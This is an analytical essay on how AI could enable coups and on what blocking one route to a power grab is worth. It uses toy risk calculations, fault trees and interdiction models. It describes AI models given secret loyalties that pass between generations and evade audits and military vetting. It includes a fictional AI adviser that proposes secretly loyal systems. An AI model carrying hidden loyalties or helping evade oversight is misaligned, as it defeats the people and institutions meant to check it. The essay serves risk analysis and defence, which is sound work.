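# What it is worth to block one route to an AI-enabled power grab when there are many

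## Routes to an AI-enabled power grab and why their number matters

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of artificial intelligence by one person or a small group to seize illegitimate control over a state or another powerful institution. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies AI strategy. They think leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one, and that established democracies are also at risk. Each of these people could attempt it by more than one route, meaning a distinct way of gaining such control. Many proposed safeguards obstruct only one route.

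Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company wants its models to serve the chief executive personally while appearing to serve everybody. The plan fails because separate teams handle separate stages of training, several people review each change to the code, and outside auditors search the finished models for hidden objectives. But the chief executive still runs the company, and could keep its best model for private use and ask it for political strategy, turn the company's revenue into factories and robots, or wait for a later model that might hide its loyalty from the auditors. A head of state, who doesn't need secrecy, could demand that the army's AI systems obey the presidency. The precautions add much safety only if all of these routes are much harder than the original plan.

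### Why AI changes the matter

People who seize power have always needed help from others. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes over the government by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing constrains the office. Venezuela is the usual example. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that soldiers in mature democracies rarely even attempt one, because they stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

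A tenth of an army can carry out a successful coup even if the majority privately opposes it. Davidson explained why in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another and want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled. They take the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and rely on the absence of visible resistance to make this believable. Still, a tenth of an army is a lot of people, any of whom might refuse or talk, and the new rulers need a functioning country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that ended up handing power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule.

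Hadshar noted in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all depend on large numbers of people being willing to cooperate. This limits what a leader can attempt, but AI workers could replace these people. The owner of an AI system can add workers by copying it, as fast as money and chips allow. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), point out that heads of state have had to keep the support of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and that company leaders similarly depend on boards and senior executives. A leader with loyal AI systems could do without that support.

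All this depends on how capable AI becomes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can do physical work through robots.

How much a would-be ruler could get out of such a workforce depends on compute and model access. Compute is the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. Model access is whether an actor can use a given AI system, and with which restrictions. Everyone might be free to use the same model while one actor owns most of the chips to run it on, and Forethought regards that case as dangerous for the same reason as exclusive access to the model. The would-be ruler also needs AI obedience, meaning an AI system's readiness to carry out whatever its controller orders, lawful or not.

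An AI system has a singular loyalty when it serves one person or small group above the law and everyone else, whether openly or secretly. A secret loyalty is a singular loyalty hidden from the system's other users and overseers. Loyalty is narrower than obedience, because a merely obedient system works for whoever controls it. A system with a secret loyalty could follow a government ministry's orders for years and still act for someone else at a decisive moment.

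### Four families of route

Insider control of models is a route open to senior people in an AI company or a state-run AI project, above all the person at the top, though Forethought also considers government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. The chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until governments and armies are running models that have it. The route requires control over training, customers in powerful institutions and a secret that holds for a long time. Secrecy looks like the weak point, because a company may keep the weights of an old model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and Davidson observed on AXRP that somebody with a better test might examine them five years later. A general-purpose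 model also wouldn't steer military drones itself. It would have to help design many specialised military systems, all ultimately answerable to the same few people, while military reviewers looked for flaws, and Davidson thought this might not be feasible. An insider who gives up on secret loyalties still has the advantage of using the newest models first.

Misuse of executive office is a route available to heads of state and the officials around them, who can pursue it openly. A president can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, or that AI in the civil service should carry out presidential directives, and can present both as ordinary good order. Once loyal systems have replaced the staff, the president no longer faces subordinates who might refuse, stall or leak. This matters most in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour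 would also let a government exercise legal powers that it never had the staff to use, for instance by prosecuting opponents selectively or watching far more of the population. This route requires enough political supporters to push the deployment through, and courts and legislators who give way. Davidson was not confident, on AXRP, that the text of the US Constitution would rule out a robot army loyal to the president, although such an army would plainly violate its intent. Davidson sees the largest risk in states such as China and Russia, whose leaders are already at least halfway through the process. Exclusive access to the best models is harder for a head of state to get than for a company chief, who has it by default.

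Military automation puts armed force at the disposal of whoever controls the machines. Forethought distinguishes four variants:

- Flawed command structure: military AI systems answer to a single person, who orders them to carry out a coup. A head of state or senior officer could do this without deceiving or hacking anyone. A rushed deployment during a crisis, with no clear rule for what the systems should do when the law and the commander disagree, might be enough.
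- Secret loyalties: the systems answer to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive of the AI project whose models helped to build them. The loyalty has to survive the military's vetting, which is easier if one project is so far ahead that nobody else has the expertise to examine its work.
- Hacking: an attacker with much stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else seizes some of the systems and disables others. If the same AI project's models designed most of the force, a small number of common flaws could expose the greater part of it.
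- Rapid, secret build-up: somebody with exclusive access to AI that can do weapons research produces a private force in automated factories before the state can react. A company executive with a large industrial base could try this, as could a head of state or senior officer who abuses procurement to equip a personal guard.

Flawed command, secret loyalties and hacking all work only if the state has already put autonomous systems into its armed forces, while a secret build-up does not require this. The whole military does not have to consist of machines, for the reason given in Singh's account. Davidson thinks a tenth of the systems would be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

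Economic dominance is the most speculative family of routes, and an actor could get far towards it without breaking any law. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could come to produce almost everything the world produces. Once AI and robots can do human work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up, so that the largest economy pulls away from the others. A country would need to start with more than half of world output and stop other countries from copying its technology, which would reduce its own trade somewhat. A company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might defend by buying up most of the world's compute. It would then need to acquire more physical capital than everybody else combined before a rival caught up. In Davidson's illustration, a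 company that starts with $1 trillion of capital, against roughly $400 trillion elsewhere, would reach $512 trillion by doubling its capital every month for nine months. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AI reaches human level, which is far too slow, but according to a later note to the piece, fast enough doubling is more plausible if AI first goes through a burst of rapid self-improvement. Davidson considers dominance by a single company "plausible" but "unlikely".

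Wealth could also weaken a state from within. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a government that draws its revenue from the AI sector instead of from its citizens' taxes and so loses a practical reason to look after them, much as some oil states have. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, which may be because strong institutions protect it or because it depends too little on oil for the damage to occur. Hadshar put oil at around 30% of revenue there, against 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Growing rich becomes a power grab only when the owner of the wealth uses it to take illegitimate control. In one scenario from Forethought, a government tries to break up an AI company that has automated much of industry, and the chief executive orders the company's robots to manufacture an army of small drones.

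### How routes combine

That scenario begins as economic dominance and ends as a secret military build-up, and several of the other routes also overlap. Planting a secret loyalty in a company's models is the first stage of a coup with military AI. Exclusive access to a superhuman adviser would help a president get loyal systems into the army. The number of routes therefore depends on how one divides them.

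Hadshar makes a broader version of the point in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 problem profile for 80,000 Hours. Hadshar argues that power grabs, economic forces and interference with the public's understanding of events reinforce one another. Control of a leading company or government makes it easier to amass wealth and steer information, wealth buys political influence that can be used to attempt a grab, and a confused public is slower to resist either the buying of influence or the grab. Hadshar puts more weight on wealth and public confusion than Davidson does, and less on the seizure of power itself.

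If two routes are alternatives, a person who finds one closed can take the other, but if one is a stage of the other, closing it may stop both. For example, a chief executive who cannot plant a loyalty in the company's own models cannot pass it on to the army's drones. How the routes relate also affects Davidson's guess at the overall risk. Asked on AXRP for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10%, called the figure very made up, and then wondered whether it should be higher because the risks from the company route and the executive route might need adding together. If so, a perfect safeguard against company coups would still leave the risk from the executive route, and more than that if blocked company leaders found allies in government.

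### Where a blocked attempt can go

Displacement is the movement of a blocked attempt to another route, place, time or actor. In the simplest case, the same actor changes route, as when a chief executive gives up on secret loyalties and turns to hacking. How often this could happen depends on what the person already has. The head of an AI company has models, money and engineers, so several routes are within reach. A general has troops but no training runs to corrupt, and would have to start almost from nothing to give a model secret loyalties.

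Blocking one actor's route might also create an opportunity for another actor. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stronger government oversight of AI companies, which might make a grab by a company harder and a grab by government officials easier. The added risk comes from the shift in power and doesn't require anyone to change plans, so evidence that thwarted individuals tend to give up would not be reassuring.

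Blocking a route may also only postpone the attempt. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to the countries most at risk of a coup. Davidson worried that this is "just a delaying tactic", since China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that want it. Delay can still be worth something, but very little unless other people use the time to build defences.

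Some people who find one route blocked may not try another. Forethought suggests that many of the people in a position to seize power would be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. It is less hopeful about stopping a determined leader, and concedes that such a person might remove many of the safeguards on the way to power. Six of its eight candidate rules for AI use are each aimed at one path to a coup, such as the rule that militaries should not develop their AI with a single provider's systems. The other two, which it labels "cross-cutting", are that AI systems should follow the law and that access to strategic capabilities should be wide.

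People who accept most of this picture can still disagree about where to put their effort. One position is that blocking a single route adds little safety because it mostly redirects the attempt. Another is that several routes depend on the same enablers, such as compute, model access and AI obedience, so a safeguard on one enabler can cover many routes. A third is that narrow safeguards are worthwhile even if some people switch routes, because others will not, and those who do may find the new route harder.

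## How to calculate what blocking one route is worth

The marginal value of a safeguard is how much it reduces total risk when added to the safeguards already in place. That value depends on what else the blocked person could do, as a simple example shows.

### One actor with four routes

Suppose there is a 10% chance that one person attempts a power grab. The person knows how likely each of four routes is to succeed and picks the one most likely to succeed. Insider control of an AI company's models would succeed 40% of the time, misuse of executive office 35%, military automation 30% and economic dominance 20%. These numbers and the variations on them are made up.

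The total risk is 10% × 40%, or 4.0%. The other three routes add nothing because the person doesn't intend to use them. If a route-specific safeguard, one that obstructs a single route and leaves the others unchanged, makes insider control impossible, the person turns to executive misuse and the risk falls to 3.5%. Blocking insider control therefore removes only half a percentage point of risk, even though that route accounted for all of the original risk.

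Blocking executive misuse as well lowers the risk to 3.0%. Blocking military automation lowers it to 2.0%, and blocking economic dominance lowers it to zero. The last block lowers the risk by 2.0 percentage points, as much as the other three together. Someone who judged this work by its early results might abandon it too soon.

The value of a safeguard depends on which other routes are already blocked. Blocking economic dominance first would achieve nothing, because the person would choose a 40% route over a 20% one anyway. Once the other routes are closed, the same safeguard is worth 2.0 points.

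It also makes little difference how thoroughly a safeguard blocks the best route. If insider control succeeded 35% of the time instead of 40%, the risk would be 3.5%, the same as if insider control were impossible. Further work on that route would not reduce the risk until someone made executive misuse harder too.

### When some people give up

So far the blocked person has always tried something else. A short formula allows for people who don't:

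reduction in risk = a × (q1 − s × q2)

Here, a is the chance of an attempt, q1 is the chance of success on the blocked route, s is the share of blocked people who switch to the best remaining route, and q2 is the chance of success on that route. For the block on insider control, a is 10%, q1 is 40% and q2 is 35%. The risk is 4% without the block. With it, the risk falls to zero if nobody switches, 1.75% if half switch, and 3.5% if everybody switches.

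The formula multiplies s, the share of blocked plotters who switch routes, by q2, the alternative route's chance of success, so halving either one reduces the remaining risk equally. For example, the risk is the same whether half of the blocked plotters switch to a route with a 35% chance of success or all of them switch to one with a 17.5% chance. Two people who agree about how often plotters switch could therefore still disagree about a safeguard's value because they disagree about how likely the alternatives are to succeed.

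When several routes are blocked in a row, the value of each block depends on why people give up. If half the opponents are opportunists who leave at the first obstacle and the other half will try anything, the risk falls from 4.0% to 1.75%, 1.5%, 1.0% and zero. The first block is worth the most because it removes the opportunists, and after that each block is worth more than the one before it, as before. If every new obstacle instead discourages half of those who are left, the risk falls from 4.0% to 1.75%, 0.75%, 0.25% and zero, and each block is worth less than the one before it. The claim that the last block is worth the most therefore depends on the opponent persisting.

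### When some routes were never open

Few people could choose among all four routes. A company chief might have only two, insider control and economic dominance. Blocking insider control then lowers the risk from 4.0% to 2.0%, even if the chief is certain to switch to economic dominance, because that route is much less likely to succeed. The reduction is four times as large as it is for the person with all four routes open.

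The value of a safeguard can differ even more between actors. Suppose a general can use only military automation, a head of state can use either military automation or executive misuse, and each has a 10% chance of making an attempt. Blocking military automation removes the entire 3.0% risk from the general. It does not reduce the risk from the head of state, who prefers executive misuse, or from the company chief, who has no army. Valuing the safeguard therefore requires knowing who is likely to make an attempt and what each of them could do instead.

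### Safeguards that act on several routes

A cross-cutting safeguard obstructs several routes at once, usually by acting on a shared enabler such as AI obedience. Suppose one such safeguard halves the chance of success on every route. Insider control is still the best route, but it now succeeds 20% of the time, and the risk falls from 4.0% to 2.0%. Route-specific safeguards would have to block the three best routes completely to reduce the risk as much.

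If the safeguard misses executive misuse, the other routes fall to 20%, 15% and 10%, but executive misuse stays at 35%, so the person chooses that and the risk is 3.5%. The risk would still be 3.5% even if the safeguard closed the other three routes completely. When everybody switches, the risk cannot fall below the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance of success on the best route that the safeguard misses.

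This gap can make a narrow safeguard valuable. In the example, a block on executive misuse is worth nothing on its own, because insider control is the better route. But the same block lowers the risk from 3.5% to 2.0% if the incomplete cross-cutting safeguard is already in place. The two kinds of safeguard are then complements, and neither is better in general.

### When nothing is displaced

The opposite assumption is that each route is a separate hazard. Imagine four people who each have a 10% chance of making an attempt, each with a different route and no alternative. Their risks are 4.0%, 3.5%, 3.0% and 2.0%. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

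1 − ∏(1 − r)

where r is the risk from one route and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the routes together. This gives 11.9%. Closing insider control lowers it to 8.3%, a reduction of about 3.7 points, compared with half a point when one person could switch freely.

| Routes blocked | One actor, always switches | One actor, half give up at each block | Four independent actors |
|---|---|---|---|
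| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 11.9% |
| Insider control | 3.5% | 1.75% | 8.3% |
| Also executive misuse | 3.0% | 0.75% | 4.9% |
| Also military automation | 2.0% | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Also economic dominance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Davidson wondered on AXRP whether to add the risk of a company coup to the risk of an executive coup. That depends on whether the two are closer to separate attempts by different people with their own reasons, in which case adding them makes sense, or to alternatives open to one person, in which case adding them would count the same danger twice.

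### Fault trees and cut sets

Engineers have long worked with the case in which nothing is displaced. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, explains one of their main methods, the fault tree. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the basic events that could cause it. An OR-gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND-gate means all of them must occur together. If the top event is a successful power grab, an OR-gate joins the routes and an AND-gate joins the requirements of each route.

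A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that produces the top event, so in this tree each one is a way of seizing power. The defender needs a smallest set of events whose absence guarantees that the power grab fails, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call a minimal path set. The terms are easy to confuse because in the study of networks, a "cut" is a set of links whose removal separates the start from the finish, which is what the defender wants.

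A simplified tree shows how to find the smallest set of blocks that closes every route. Assume, only for illustration, that the requirements are:

- Insider control: AI obedience and model access.
- Executive misuse: AI obedience and political support.
- Military automation: AI obedience and automated forces.
- Economic dominance: compute and model access.

Removing AI obedience closes three routes and leaves economic dominance, so the risk for the person with all four routes falls to 2.0%. Also removing either model access or compute closes the last route. This takes two blocks instead of the four needed to block each route separately. A defender who can't remove AI obedience needs three blocks, on model access, political support and automated forces.

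The way an analyst draws the tree can hide that blocking one shared enabler would block several routes. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of an event that happens when A occurs together with either B or C. The tree can show A once, or it can show two combinations, A with B and A with C. The two versions are logically equivalent, but only the first makes it obvious that preventing A is enough to prevent the event. A list of routes resembles the second version because it repeats the shared enabler under each heading.

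Fault tree analysis also has a measure of what a block is worth, called Risk Reduction Worth. It is the fall in the probability of the top event when the analyst sets one basic event's probability to zero and holds the others constant. For the four independent actors, blocking insider control has a Risk Reduction Worth of 3.7 points. This is often a reasonable way to value repairs to a machine, because fixing one valve doesn't usually make another more likely to leak. But a person who is blocked can switch to another route, and holding the other probabilities constant ignores this by setting s at zero. An analyst can add dependencies between routes to a fault tree, but has to work out what they are first.

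The US government ran into this problem when it assessed the risk of bioterrorism in 2006. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised how the assessment modelled terrorist behaviour. The assessment used an event tree, working forwards from causes to consequences, and treated terrorists' decisions as random events, so the probability that they would choose an attack did not depend on how much damage it would do. In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee proposed modelling them as decisions instead. In one version, the government first chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has prepared. If the government has bought a vaccine against one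 form of attack, for example, the model has to allow for an attacker who knows this.

### Planning for an opponent who reroutes

Research on network interdiction deals with this sort of opponent. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, consider a network in which one side wants to get from a start to a finish by the shortest path. The other side, the interdictor, has a limited budget for destroying links or making them longer. The interdictor acts first and solves

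maximise, over affordable blocks: the minimum, over remaining paths, of path length

The minimum inside the problem represents rerouting. For each set of blocks, the traveller takes the best remaining route, and the interdictor chooses the set that makes that route as bad as possible. This is easy in the example with four routes, but in a large network the paths share links and there can be far too many combinations to check one at a time. Israeli and Wood developed algorithms that solved such problems orders of magnitude faster than a direct approach.

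*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applies similar methods to the US border near Yuma, Arizona. It gives each link in a network of roads and footpaths a probability that an infiltrator would pass along it undetected. The chance of completing a route undetected is the product of the probabilities along it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the infiltrator's safest route becomes a shortest-path problem. Without new security, the infiltrator walks through downtown Yuma with a 4% chance of detection. Adding a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raises this to only 7%, because the infiltrator can see these measures and avoid the most dangerous ones. A second checkpoint raises it to 11%.

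Hidden measures did far better. One concealed sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the downtown route raised detection to 60%, because the infiltrator didn't know of any reason to take another route. In the formula, secrecy reduced s to zero. Brown and colleagues doubted the absolute figures but thought the comparison plausible, and they expected infiltrators to learn about the measures eventually. *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information* covers more general cases where the two sides know different things about the network, and it also reports better results for the interdictor than when both know the same things. A company chief would be harder to surprise than a stranger at a border, because the chief may have approved the company's safeguards.

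Another model in Brown and colleagues shows that protecting every target in the attacker's preferred plan can leave losses higher than necessary. In a standard test electricity grid with 69 power lines, a defender protected eight lines and an attacker then destroyed four. With no defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. If the defender protected all four lines in that attack and used the other four protections as well as possible, the attacker would switch to different lines and still cause losses of $538,192 an hour. The best defence protected only two of the four original targets and reduced losses to $421,028 an hour. Losses were almost 28% higher under the first defence because it put too much into stopping an attack that the attacker could replace.

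### What the calculation leaves out

In the example, the chance of an attempt, *a*, stays at 10% whatever the defender does. A safeguard that deters people from trying would lower *a*, so it would be worth more than the formula gives.

The example also gives every block the same cost. Suppose instead that the safeguard that halves the chance of success on every route costs as much as two route-specific blocks. A defender who can afford one block should close insider control, which brings the risk to 3.5%. A defender with twice the money should buy the cross-cutting safeguard instead, which brings the risk to 2.0%, because the best two route-specific blocks would only bring it to 3.0%. Adding to the best small plan doesn't always produce the best larger one, which is why Brown and colleagues criticise ranked lists of things to protect. A town with one bomb-disposal truck should station it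 in the centre, but a town with two may do best to station them in two other places.

Successful power grabs may also differ in how much harm they do. If h1 and h2 are the harms from a successful power grab by the blocked and remaining routes, blocking reduces expected harm by a × (q1 × h1 − s × q2 × h2). If there is full switching (s = 1) and a power grab through executive office does twice as much harm as one through insider control, blocking insider control would increase expected harm by 75%, even though it makes success less likely.

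Blocking a route can also backfire if people misjudge their chances. Someone might wrongly believe that economic dominance is the best route. The risk from this person is 2.0%, but if a safeguard closes that route and the person turns to insider control, the risk rises to 4.0%. Brown and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker because a defender can do no worse against an ignorant one. This assumption gives a cautious estimate of the total risk, but it can overstate the value of a particular block, which can be negative when the attacker has been making a mistake.

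Finally, the defender may not know all the routes. Suppose there is a fifth route, with a 25% chance of success, that only the would-be ruler has thought of. Closing the four known routes in order then takes the risk from 4.0% to 3.5%, 3.0%, 2.5% and 2.5% again. The last block, which was worth more than any other when the list was complete, is now worth nothing. A safeguard that halved the chance of success on every route would still lower the risk to 2.0%, if the unknown route relied on the same enabler as the others.

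## The view that blocking one route mostly redirects the attempt

Sceptics about narrow safeguards think that somebody who finds one route to an AI-enabled power grab blocked will usually have another that is nearly as good. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. Few people could seize power with AI, and those few are capable and well resourced.
2. They want power and don't much care which route gives it to them.
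3. Several routes are open to them.
4. AI advice makes it cheap to find and prepare another route.
5. So a block on one route changes the method more than it changes the risk.

The view depends most on the claim that several routes are open. Even somebody who is determined, rich and well advised can't switch without another route. The routes also have to be open to the same person at the same time, with a similar chance of success. In the earlier example, the same block was worth four times as much against a company chief with two routes as against a person with four.

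### Who would try again

Forethought expects the group of people who could seize power to be small and perhaps to shrink. Few organisations can pay for the largest training runs, and governments may merge their projects. Inside each project, AI systems may replace the researchers who now have access to the best models. The people left in charge would have large budgets and long experience of getting what they want, so a single audit probably would not stop them.

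But people who want power may care how they get it. A chief executive might quietly train a model to favour the company's leadership yet be unwilling to order drones to attack ministers, because giving that order risks prison or death and is much harder to explain away. If the blocked person is an opportunist, there may be no attempt to redirect. Forethought points out that presidents and chief executives have everyday reasons to want AI systems that obey them, whether or not they intend to seize power later.

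Power can also become concentrated without anybody trying to concentrate it, a distinction Hadshar draws in a set of research notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025). Politicians who spend ten years dismantling a democracy are seeking power. If competing companies release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, the result might be just as bad although nobody planned it. The redirection argument applies to the politicians but not clearly to the companies, although competition might produce the same result by another path. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that it may sometimes make sense to treat such structural forces as adversaries, but was unsure, and thought the real danger would probably involve powerful people acting strategically.

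### Whether another route is open

Different actors have different routes, since a general has no training runs and a company chief has no army. The speed of AI progress also limits which routes are open. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that a company could build a secret robot army only after a very large intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. A head of state who makes military AI personally loyal needs no such explosion, and could succeed even if many companies sold equally good systems. Hadshar expects most of the economic routes to open late. A blocked person therefore has fewer alternatives in any given year than a list of every conceivable route suggests.

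The sceptic's best reply is that AI could open routes that used to be closed. Human followers are specialised, but an AI workforce could both draft legislation and design drones, so its owner could move it from one plan to another without recruiting anybody. It could also plan quickly. Forethought thinks an advanced system might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. It also tells a fictional story about Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, who fears that the Pentagon will turn the project's technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only Reeves can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and the story ends with combat robots surrounding the White House.

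In the story, though, Reeves already controls the training of every new model. The same advice would do little for a general with no access to the project. Forethought also admits that it isn't clear how far AI will outdo people at political strategy. AI advice makes switching routes much easier for people who lack a plan than for people who lack factories, troops or access to a training run. It also helps only people whose AI adviser will still answer them after the safeguard is in place.

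A powerful leader who can remove the block may not need another route. Forethought hopes to make removal hard. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing information or a share in decisions. A chief executive would also struggle to justify abolishing a security measure that barely slows researchers down. These obstacles would probably delay a leader with many rivals longer than one who has already subdued them.

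### What switching costs

Changing routes takes time, and a company's advantage may not last. AI companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects that a few months could be an enormous lead once AI speeds up AI research. If a chief executive spends those months on a plan that fails, competitors may catch up. The same delay would matter less to a head of state who had merged all the country's AI projects into one, because the merger could give the project a lead of many years.

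Switching also gives other people a chance to notice the attempt. Suppose investigators in the four-route example catch 30% of the people who switch to executive misuse before they can act. The remaining risk is 10% × 35% × 70%, or about 2.5%, instead of 3.5%. Blocking insider control then removes about 1.5 percentage points of risk instead of half a point, even though everybody still switches.

A block is more likely to expose people who meet it after they have begun to act. A chief executive who orders engineers to plant a secret loyalty, and fails, leaves witnesses and computer logs. Forethought recommends that companies review such logs and that AI systems alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. There is no such trace if the chief executive reads the audit rules in advance and chooses another plan. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger against safeguards that everybody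 can see, as it was at the border near Yuma.

### When the risk moves to another actor

Even if the blocked person gives up for good, a safeguard may make a power grab easier for somebody else. In the 80,000 Hours interview hosted by Zershaaneh Qureshi on 18 December 2025, Hadshar worried that some measures against power grabs might just be "shifting probability mass around" between actors without lowering the total.

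One of Hadshar's examples is the alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Suppose an AI company sells systems to a government and secretly keeps the ability to switch them off. A malicious chief executive could use this control in a coup, but a well-meaning one could use it to stop a president who orders the systems to help cancel an election. A good audit would find the hidden control in both cases, which would make a company coup harder but also remove one way for the company to resist the president.

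This protection is uncomfortable to rely on because it depends on the good intentions of an executive whom nobody elected and whose power nobody knows about. More open measures can provide some of the same benefit. Forethought suggests contract terms that limit what a government may do with a company's systems. It also suggests giving autonomous weapons off-switches that people control and that don't depend on the AI's judgement. Audits would also expose a loyalty that somebody had planted on behalf of a government official. They would do less against a president who demands loyalty openly, so the shift that Hadshar describes could still happen.

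Hadshar's other example is government oversight of AI companies. To stop a company coup, officials may need to know what the company's best models can do and have the authority to halt their use. An official with that authority could abuse it, for instance by threatening to halt a profitable product unless the company provides an obedient version for the president's office. In Forethought's fictional account of a coup by hacking, a government takes over AI development on security grounds and restricts the most advanced cyber capabilities to the president and a few officials. When the legislature resists, the president uses those capabilities to seize the army's robots.

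That government does much more than oversee companies, and a better design could avoid much of the danger. Forethought would give information about AI projects to legislators from all major parties and to independent auditors, as well as to the executive. If several bodies share the new authority, weakening the company doesn't have to strengthen the president. The transfer of risk is largest when one office gets all the authority.

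Blocking one route would also have to help another actor quite a lot to cancel the benefit. Suppose a company chief with two routes and a head of state each have a 10% chance of making an attempt. In the earlier example, blocking insider control lowered the risk from the chief from 4% to 2%. If the two act independently, the head of state's chance of success would have to rise from 35% to about 55% to leave the total risk unchanged. A smaller rise would reduce the value of the block without eliminating it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much an audit would help a head of state.

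People may also disagree about whether a transfer of risk is bad. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some people would rather have Google than the US government as dictator of the world, because they think Google would be more competent. Others would prefer the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks. Someone with a strong preference might accept a safeguard that leaves the total risk unchanged.

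Qureshi asked how much anyone could do to prevent power from concentrating, as opposed to choosing who ends up with it. Hadshar answered that many people still have a little power each, and that AI tools might help them act together. But a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help people plan a coup. Hadshar compared the task to writing the US Constitution, where each new check needed another to restrain it until the whole seemed balanced enough.

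### When the power grab comes late

A block may also fail because the world has changed by the time anybody tries to seize power. Hadshar thinks power grabs may often come at the end of a long and messy process. A new kind of organisation of people and AI systems might attempt one, and rules that protect today's US government from a coup might not apply to it. The defender then has the same problem as in the earlier example with an unknown fifth route.

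Some early safeguards could still affect late attempts. If each generation of AI systems passes a secret loyalty to the next, stopping the loyalty from starting would also protect systems not yet designed. Hadshar is also cautious about how much to conclude from the point about timing, because people can more easily influence events in a world like the present one, and a great deal of AI labour may be available to help deal with later dangers. Late power grabs are therefore a stronger objection to rules written for particular institutions than to protections for the process of building AI.

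### Measures that ease one danger and worsen another

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies similar reasoning to AI risk as a whole in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Barak considers five overlapping ways in which advanced AI could turn out very badly:

- people use it to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon
- people lose control of it
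- a few people gain control of a democratic country
- authoritarian countries gain power over democracies
- many smaller problems combine into what Barak calls a "hot mess"

Barak is especially interested in the trade-off between control and distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might keep them from terrorists, but it would give a few people an advantage over everyone else. Making them widely available would reduce that advantage but might help terrorists.

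Barak's example of a hot mess shows how this could happen without anyone plotting it. People blame AI for job losses, opposition slows the building of data centres, and companies reserve scarce compute for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so the best systems are available only for national security and for research inside AI companies. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike while it has an advantage. The restriction may make another terrorist attack less likely, but it creates exclusive access that somebody could use to seize power.

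In the example, the government's response to one danger makes others worse, which could happen even if every terrorist gave up. This supports the idea that safeguards can shift risk from one danger to another, but it differs from a redirected attempt because the terrorists don't switch to a coup.

Barak still sees a use for targeted measures, and wants restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" because broad ones are more likely to concentrate power. Barak also recommends measures that should help in most of the scenarios, such as better technical safety, updated surveillance laws, and strong AI for the bodies that oversee government. Control and distribution can also be compatible. Forethought argues that giving several trusted groups access to a dangerous capability, and monitoring how they use it, can limit both the risk of a coup and the risk that terrorists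 obtain the capability.

### Turning one kind of power into another

People who accept the redirection argument can still disagree about how different the new route could be from the blocked one. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. If these convert easily into one another, a company chief who can't corrupt a model could use money to win an election or build an army. Otherwise, the chief will probably need another route that relies on wealth or technical skill.

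People often convert one kind of power into another. Rich people pay for political campaigns, preachers turn a following into votes, and generals use troops to take office. But many people have a lot of one kind of power and little of the others. The head of a tax authority can ruin a business but may be unable to win an election. As Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours objected, even the richest people can't simply decide major policies.

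Hadshar expects AI to make wealth in particular easier to convert into other kinds of power. Today a billionaire has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and organisations become hard to run beyond a certain size. AI workers would remove both obstacles, whether the work was law, propaganda or weapons design. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* adds that weakening one check on power makes it easier to weaken the rest.

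AI labour might not make every conversion easy. Copies of a system can write a candidate's speeches, but voters still have to elect the candidate, and officials have to accept the result. That limit would weaken if AI systems replaced the officials.

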